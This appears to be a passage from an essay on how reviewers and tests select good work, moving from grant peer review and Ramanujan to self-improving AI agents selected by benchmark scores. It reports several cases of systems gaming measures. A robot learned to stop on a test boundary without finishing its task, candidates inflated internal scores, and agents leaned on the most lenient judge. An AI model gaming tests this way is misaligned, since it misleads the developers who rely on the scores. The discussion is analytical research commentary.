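The 54% is close to the 55% accuracy of the judge in the first section, but a panel assesses each proposal only once. A panel can improve a funder's results over many years and still be barely able to tell which of two good proposals is better.

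Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best fifth of applications and the funder could then choose among them at random. *Research Funding* argues for a lottery on similar grounds. This would save effort but lose some of the information in the scores. For example, grants with scores of 2 or better received clearly more citations than the rest. Neither study can show how many breakthroughs the panels turned down, because both include only funded grants.

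### Proposals that are new to everyone

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested whether expert evaluators mark down new ideas. They ran a grant competition at a US medical school, which attracted 150 short proposals about endocrine disease. Each of 142 experienced medical researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or what other evaluators thought.

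Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own research. The difference between the closest and the most distant pairings was about one point. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that self-interest caused this. Senior and junior evaluators behaved alike, for example, and scores didn't drop suddenly for the proposals most likely to compete with an evaluator's own work. They think specialists give lower scores because they notice more faults.

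The researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature, using the standard keywords that librarians attach to medical papers. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth scored markedly worse. With other features of the proposals held constant, the least and most novel differed by an estimated 2.7 points, based only on the 689 scores given to proposals from inside the university. Specialists marked novelty down about as much as outsiders did.

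Nobody knows how good the proposals were, so the most novel ones may have deserved their low scores. If they didn't, consulting more experts makes the wrong ranking more likely. Suppose a novel proposal deserves a 7 and a conventional one a 6, but evaluators take 1.5 points off the first for its novelty. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.7, three evaluators per proposal would rank the novel one first about 36% of the time. With 14 evaluators that falls to about 22%, and with 100 to about 2%. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* notes that hiding names from evaluators can't correct such a discount either.

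Novel papers also seem to take longer to gain recognition. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) counted a paper as novel if it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to become top-cited eventually, but not in the first few years, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals. Their citation counts also varied more, which gave cautious reviewers some reason to hesitate. A funder that judged its decisions by citations after three years would conclude that it had been right to avoid such work.

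Established scientists may discourage new approaches without rejecting any papers. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied areas of the life sciences after a leading researcher died unexpectedly early. The researcher's collaborators published less in the area, while people who had never worked with the researcher published more. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders appear to have been reluctant to challenge the leader of a field. If so, studies of rejected papers underestimate the problem, because some of the work never reached a reviewer.

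### Hardy and Ramanujan

In January 1913, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras who had no degree. It contained about 120 results, almost all without proof. Two other Cambridge mathematicians, H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson, had reportedly received similar letters and done nothing. Hardy went through the results with his colleague J. E. Littlewood and soon decided that Ramanujan was a mathematician of the highest class. According to Paul Erdős, Hardy later rated Ramanujan's natural talent far above his own, giving himself 25, Littlewood 30 and Ramanujan 100.

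Hardy could check a good deal of the letter. He knew that some of the results were already in print, and he managed to prove others, with more trouble than he expected. In the theory of prime numbers, where he was an expert, he could see that some of Ramanujan's claims were false. A few formulas defeated him completely. One of them states that

1 / (1 + e^(−2π) / (1 + e^(−4π) / (1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (1 + √5)/2) · e^(2π/5).

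Hardy had never seen anything like the formula and couldn't prove it. But anyone with a table of logarithms can calculate both sides, and the first two steps of the fraction on the left are enough to give 0.998136, the same value as the right. An invented formula would almost never match to six decimal places, although a match isn't a proof.

Hardy thought the results he couldn't prove had to be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to make them up and because great mathematicians were more common than frauds of such skill. The results he had checked also gave him a reason to trust Ramanujan on the others, much as Goldman's novice trusts an expert whose predictions have come true. Hardy then brought Ramanujan to Cambridge, where he could watch him work and ask for proofs. Other mathematicians published proofs of the strange formulas in the 1920s.

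Hardy's recognition of Ramanujan is good evidence against the idea that judges can't recognize ability greater than their own, but it depended on conditions that are often missing. A weaker mathematician can check a stronger one's results, and Hardy knew far more than Ramanujan about what counts as a proof. Baker and Hobson were accomplished mathematicians too, but they passed Ramanujan over, so being able to check the letter wasn't enough. The reader also had to be willing to spend an evening on it. We know about Ramanujan because someone recognized him, and there is no record of how many people in his position wrote letters that nobody answered.

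### Recognition that comes later

Defenders of scientific institutions can reply that a first verdict matters less than the later tests, when other laboratories try to repeat a result, engineers try to use it, and its predictions succeed or fail. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* notes that the NIH has supported most of the landmark studies that led to Nobel prizes. The record is impressive, but an agency that funds so much research would support many such studies even if it chose rather badly among good applications.

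The history of continental drift fits the reply better. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. Most geologists rejected the idea for decades, partly with good reason, because he had no plausible account of what could move a continent. In the 1960s, surveys of the ocean floor found magnetic patterns that a spreading seabed would produce, and most geologists accepted the idea within a few years. They had measurements that settled the question, but they were not much cleverer than the geologists of 1925. This supports the view that institutions recognize breakthroughs by their outcomes more than it supports confidence in expert judgment.

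The correction took about fifty years. Even much shorter delays add up when each step depends on the one before, as in a chain of successors. If a dependable verdict on each decision took three years, twenty decisions would take sixty years. A developer could shorten this by trying several candidates at once, if the trials are affordable and don't interfere with one another.

Waiting also helps only if the rejected work survives. A paper rejected by one journal can appear in another, as the 14 most cited medical papers did, and readers can then discover what the first editors missed. But if a proposal is rejected, the experiment may never take place. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of rejected projects, along with the lines of research they belonged to. Those projects produce no results that could show whether the reviewers were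 wrong.

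## Can AI research supply the outcomes that selection needs?

A Go program can test a candidate successor in a match, without having to judge it. AI research has no exact equivalent, but developers can use other results as substitutes. These differ in how much they cover and how long they take.

| Result | What it measures | Usual wait | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | How well a model predicts text | Minutes for a small model, months for a large one | Whether the model can do useful work |
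| Benchmarks | Share of set tasks solved | Hours or days | Anything the tasks don't cover |
| Human comparison | Which answers people prefer | Days or weeks | Mistakes that voters don't notice |
| Use in real work | Time saved, code accepted, money earned | Months | What would have happened without the model |

Training loss is the closest thing AI research has to a game score. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the one that came next. If the loss falls by 0.1, the model typically gives about 10% more probability to the correct next word or piece. Anyone can compare two training methods by their loss without understanding why one works better.

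*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments that depend on such scores. In Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, an agent repeatedly changes a small model's training code, and each trial gets a score on a fixed objective, such as the loss. In another experiment, agents searched for faster ways to train the small model NanoGPT and reportedly beat the human baseline. But a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and testing whether it does can take months.

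Results from real work are harder to interpret. Google has used algorithms found by AlphaEvolve in its own AI infrastructure, where engineers can measure how fast they run. Anthropic's claim that its model Claude writes over 80% of the company's merged code is weaker evidence, because merging depends on a reviewer's approval. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document about the models doesn't mention this contribution.

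### Agents that select by test score

Most self-modifying systems use benchmarks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that edits its own program. The language model inside the agent stays the same, and only the software around it changes, such as its editing tools and workflow. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of past agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
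2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts programming tasks with automatic tests. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and tested roughly six candidates a day, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training run tested 700 candidates in three days.

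Unlike AlphaGo Zero's gate, the archive keeps agents that score below their parents. The best agent had two such ancestors, which a strict gate would have rejected. A lower score may also have been due to chance, because the test was small. Zhang and colleagues also tried always building on the latest working version, but this did worse because one bad change made later improvements harder.

The improvements also appeared with another model and on another test. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the best one 59.5%. The best agent also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. An agent developed on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. The agents added features such as making several attempts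 at a task and having a model choose the best, so selection by test scores had favoured an agent that uses judgment.

A 30-point gain is easy to detect, but most improvements are smaller. An agent that solves half of all tasks will score within about 3.5 points of 50% on two thirds of 200-task tests. If one such agent is two points better than another, a developer would need to test each on roughly 3,400 tasks to rank them correctly 95% of the time, assuming independent results. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. Testing both agents on the same tasks reduces the number needed.

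### High scorers with poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the assumption that an agent that scores better at coding will also be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing agents' scores with the success of their descendants. The scores that earlier methods used to choose parents correlated only weakly to moderately with descendants' success, at 0.27 to 0.44. Even at 0.44, scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in that success.

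Their own system judges an agent by its whole lineage. It adds up the tests passed by the agent and all its descendants so far, then divides by the number they attempted. In this invented example, the agent with the lower score has the better lineage:

| | Agent's own tests | Descendants' tests | Whole lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 of 50 (40%) | 90 of 150 | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Agent B | 25 of 50 (50%) | 35 of 100 | 60 of 150 (40%) |

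The lineage measure correlated with long-term success at 0.78 and 0.63 on the two benchmarks. It has a natural advantage because it includes results from descendants. The system reached 56.7% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, using less than half the computing time of the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that a later system reached 78.3% on the same 60 tasks, though with a different underlying model.

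This is a problem for any loop that accepts a successor based on the successor's own score, but the loop doesn't have to rely on judgment instead, because descendants' scores are also external ground truth. Those scores are available only after the system has spent time and money building the descendants. A new agent has no descendants, so its lineage score at first is just its own score.

### How selection inflates scores

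Even with correct tests, choosing the highest scorer exaggerates progress. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate this effect for a loop that tries changes that do nothing and accepts any whose score beats the best so far. If the random errors in the scores are independent, a loop that tries 99 such changes will, on average, accept about four (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 4.2) and end with a score about 2.5 standard deviations above the first. On a test of 60 tasks with a true success rate of 50%, that is a false gain of 16 percentage points.

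The false gain is smaller if the candidates' errors overlap, as they do when all candidates face the same tasks. It can't explain most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement. If 80 versions no better than the original had each attempted 200 tasks, the best score would have exceeded the initial 20% by about seven points through chance, but the actual gain was 30 points. The effect may explain part of the Polyglot result, because the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

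Gains often shrink on new tasks for other reasons too. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a related method that creates new agents by comparing existing ones. Accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 Polyglot tasks used for selection, but the finished agent gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks. Those benchmarks may be harder, so the figures aren't directly comparable. In a robotics project, every change the system accepted had passed its tests, yet after 123 rounds the robot had never completed the target task. The test for reaching an object had a spherical boundary, and the robot had learned to stop exactly on it.

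A developer can guard against this by testing systems on tasks that play no part in selection. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement and found such tests in 60% of them. Only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results outside it, so for most studies we can't tell whether the gain would happen again.

Evidence that systems become better at making improvements is scarcer still. To test this directly, researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, then compare what they produce. Only four of 26 studies that claimed a better improver had done this. In one, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. An agent discovered by another system, AIDE², was compared with one that people had designed. Their results were 0.780 and 0.782, which the system's developers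 called inconclusive.

These counts have a large margin of error. An AI assistant did most of the initial coding of the studies. People independently coded a random sample, and where they disagreed with the AI, a third reader sided with the people in 174 of 177 cases. In that sample, only 45% of the self-described studies used tasks unseen during selection, and 14% tested repeated runs. The search also covered only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. The findings concern what researchers reported, so they don't show that the other systems failed to improve.

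### Stronger signals and stronger improvement

The July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues found stronger improvement with signals closer to formal proof. It also describes an experiment that isolates the effect of a check. Models criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round restarted progress.

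Chen and two colleagues sorted the 1,250 papers mainly with keyword rules, and one person made the corrections. The three work at the companies DeepGrounding and AlphaAvatar and at the Illinois Institute of Technology. About three quarters of the papers date from 2026, so few have been out long enough for others to try replicating them. The survey includes work done inside AI companies only if the companies published it. It is therefore better evidence of where researchers have found good signals than of how far a company could get with them.

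A-Evolve-Training ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model through four rounds without human intervention. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and placed eighth out of about 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, the system detected that candidates were setting records on its internal measure without improving on the external one. It then began treating high internal scores as evidence against a candidate.

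Chen and colleagues see this as a system correcting its own faulty measure, but Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that the system used the public leaderboard inside its loop. It could discover that one score was misleading by comparing it with another. If both scores had missed the same problem, the system could not have found it this way.

### Faulty and exhausted benchmarks

The SWE-bench problems turned out to be a poor reference for strong systems. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or one in six of the full set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 42% of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier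 4 (v2)* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of its hardest tier in September, which leaves almost no room to measure a better successor. Scores can also depend on the software around a model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing context.

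Faulty tests hurt the best candidates most. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and the tests for 10 of them reject every correct solution. A candidate that solves all 100 problems correctly scores 90. Another candidate solves only 85 of the 90 problems with sound tests, but it memorized the answers that pass the 10 faulty tests during training, so it scores 95. The better candidate loses because the faulty tests reject its correct solutions, just as a judge with false beliefs would reject correct answers that contradict them.

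Developers can repair a benchmark or write a harder one, and so far they have managed to replace tests that became too easy. But people have to find the errors in the old test and decide what the new one should contain. Both tasks get harder once the systems can solve problems that the people writing the test can't.

### Research questions without a score

A lot of AI research has no benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues chose two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public and gave each paper's main question to a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

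The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their literature reviews impressed the authors. But the agents gave up on promising ideas too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tested a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. A second test on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced similar failures.

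Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also co-wrote the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and had spent months on their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues call the papers unambiguously poor, and they published the reviews so that others could check them. The experiment is probably good evidence about these agents on these questions, but it is weak evidence of how newer systems would do on others.

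Judging open-ended research can also take a lot of time and expertise. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested 80 candidates in two weeks, but here two verdicts required two six-day projects and graders who knew the questions unusually well. A self-improving system couldn't get thousands of verdicts this way, so it would need an automatic judge.

The agents had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It raised many of the same objections as the human graders and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. The rejections alone therefore don't show that the model was better at judging research than at doing it, though it could have been. An outside AI reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. A system that can consult several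 judges may learn to rely on the most lenient one.

Other results give more reason to doubt automatic judges of research. In SoundnessBench, by Chen and colleagues, twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already rated, and were consistently too optimistic. In another test, automatic reviewers that read only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviews that also examined the code and data showed that these ratings were too high.

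Agents do better when a research question comes with a measurable target. In an alignment research experiment by Wen and colleagues, summarized by Kirgis and colleagues, several agents worked in parallel on ways to train a stronger model using a weaker model's supervision. The score was the resulting model's performance, and the agents reportedly beat a human comparison of limited scope. People had already judged the question worth asking and chosen this score to answer it.

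### An index and 722 manuscripts

Two results from autumn 2026 suggest rapid progress in automated research. Anthropic (2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so the rater may share errors with the system it rates. The same error in both months would not by itself create a large increase, but a model might credit newer models with more of the work because it finds their style more convincing. The index also measures only who does the work, so it could rise without the laboratory choosing better successors.

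OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) accompanied 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a proof checker. OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors.

Even for the checked proofs, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Lean's checks also don't show which of the 722 results matter. If one model proved 700 minor facts and another proved a single theorem that opened up a new field, ranking them by accepted proofs would put the first model ahead. Mathematicians might recognize the theorem's importance at once, or only after years of seeing what others can do with it.

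### Enough outcomes, or a choice of what to measure

On an optimistic view, AI research already supplies enough outcomes to sustain self-improvement. Much of the work of building AI can be scored, including training efficiency, code speed and success on programming tasks. A developer can combine many scores, so no single one has to capture everything that makes a system better. The developer can also hide some scores from the selection process and add new ones when the old ones stop being useful. A faster training method also speeds up other experiments, including those that nobody chose using a score.

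On the other reading, someone still has to judge what to measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its tools, but it can't change its benchmark or the rules for choosing parents. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, observe that even the most advanced systems of this kind depend on external benchmarks and criteria designed by people. A badly chosen measure can do more harm than a mistaken verdict on one candidate, because it can misdirect every step that relies on it rather than a single one.

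*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a useful verdict may be missing. The result may take years to arrive, as in a drug trial with a clear measure of success, or a suitable measure may not exist yet, as with some new concepts. The concept of entropy, for example, turned out to be useful through theories and machines that people developed after they had it, so no earlier test could have measured its full usefulness. The paper reports no experiments, and a self-improving system might advance a great deal without inventing anything comparable to entropy. But the paper's argument identifies a kind of progress that selection based on a fixed set of benchmarks would tend to reject.

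The optimistic reading seems right about coding and training efficiency, where systems that select by score have made large gains. It is much less convincing about choosing research directions, where the available judges are either expensive or unproven. People could keep making those choices while machines do the rest, and if such choices are rare, this might barely slow progress. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined scores. Until that is known, nobody can say how far AI systems could keep improving their successors by selecting on outcomes alone.
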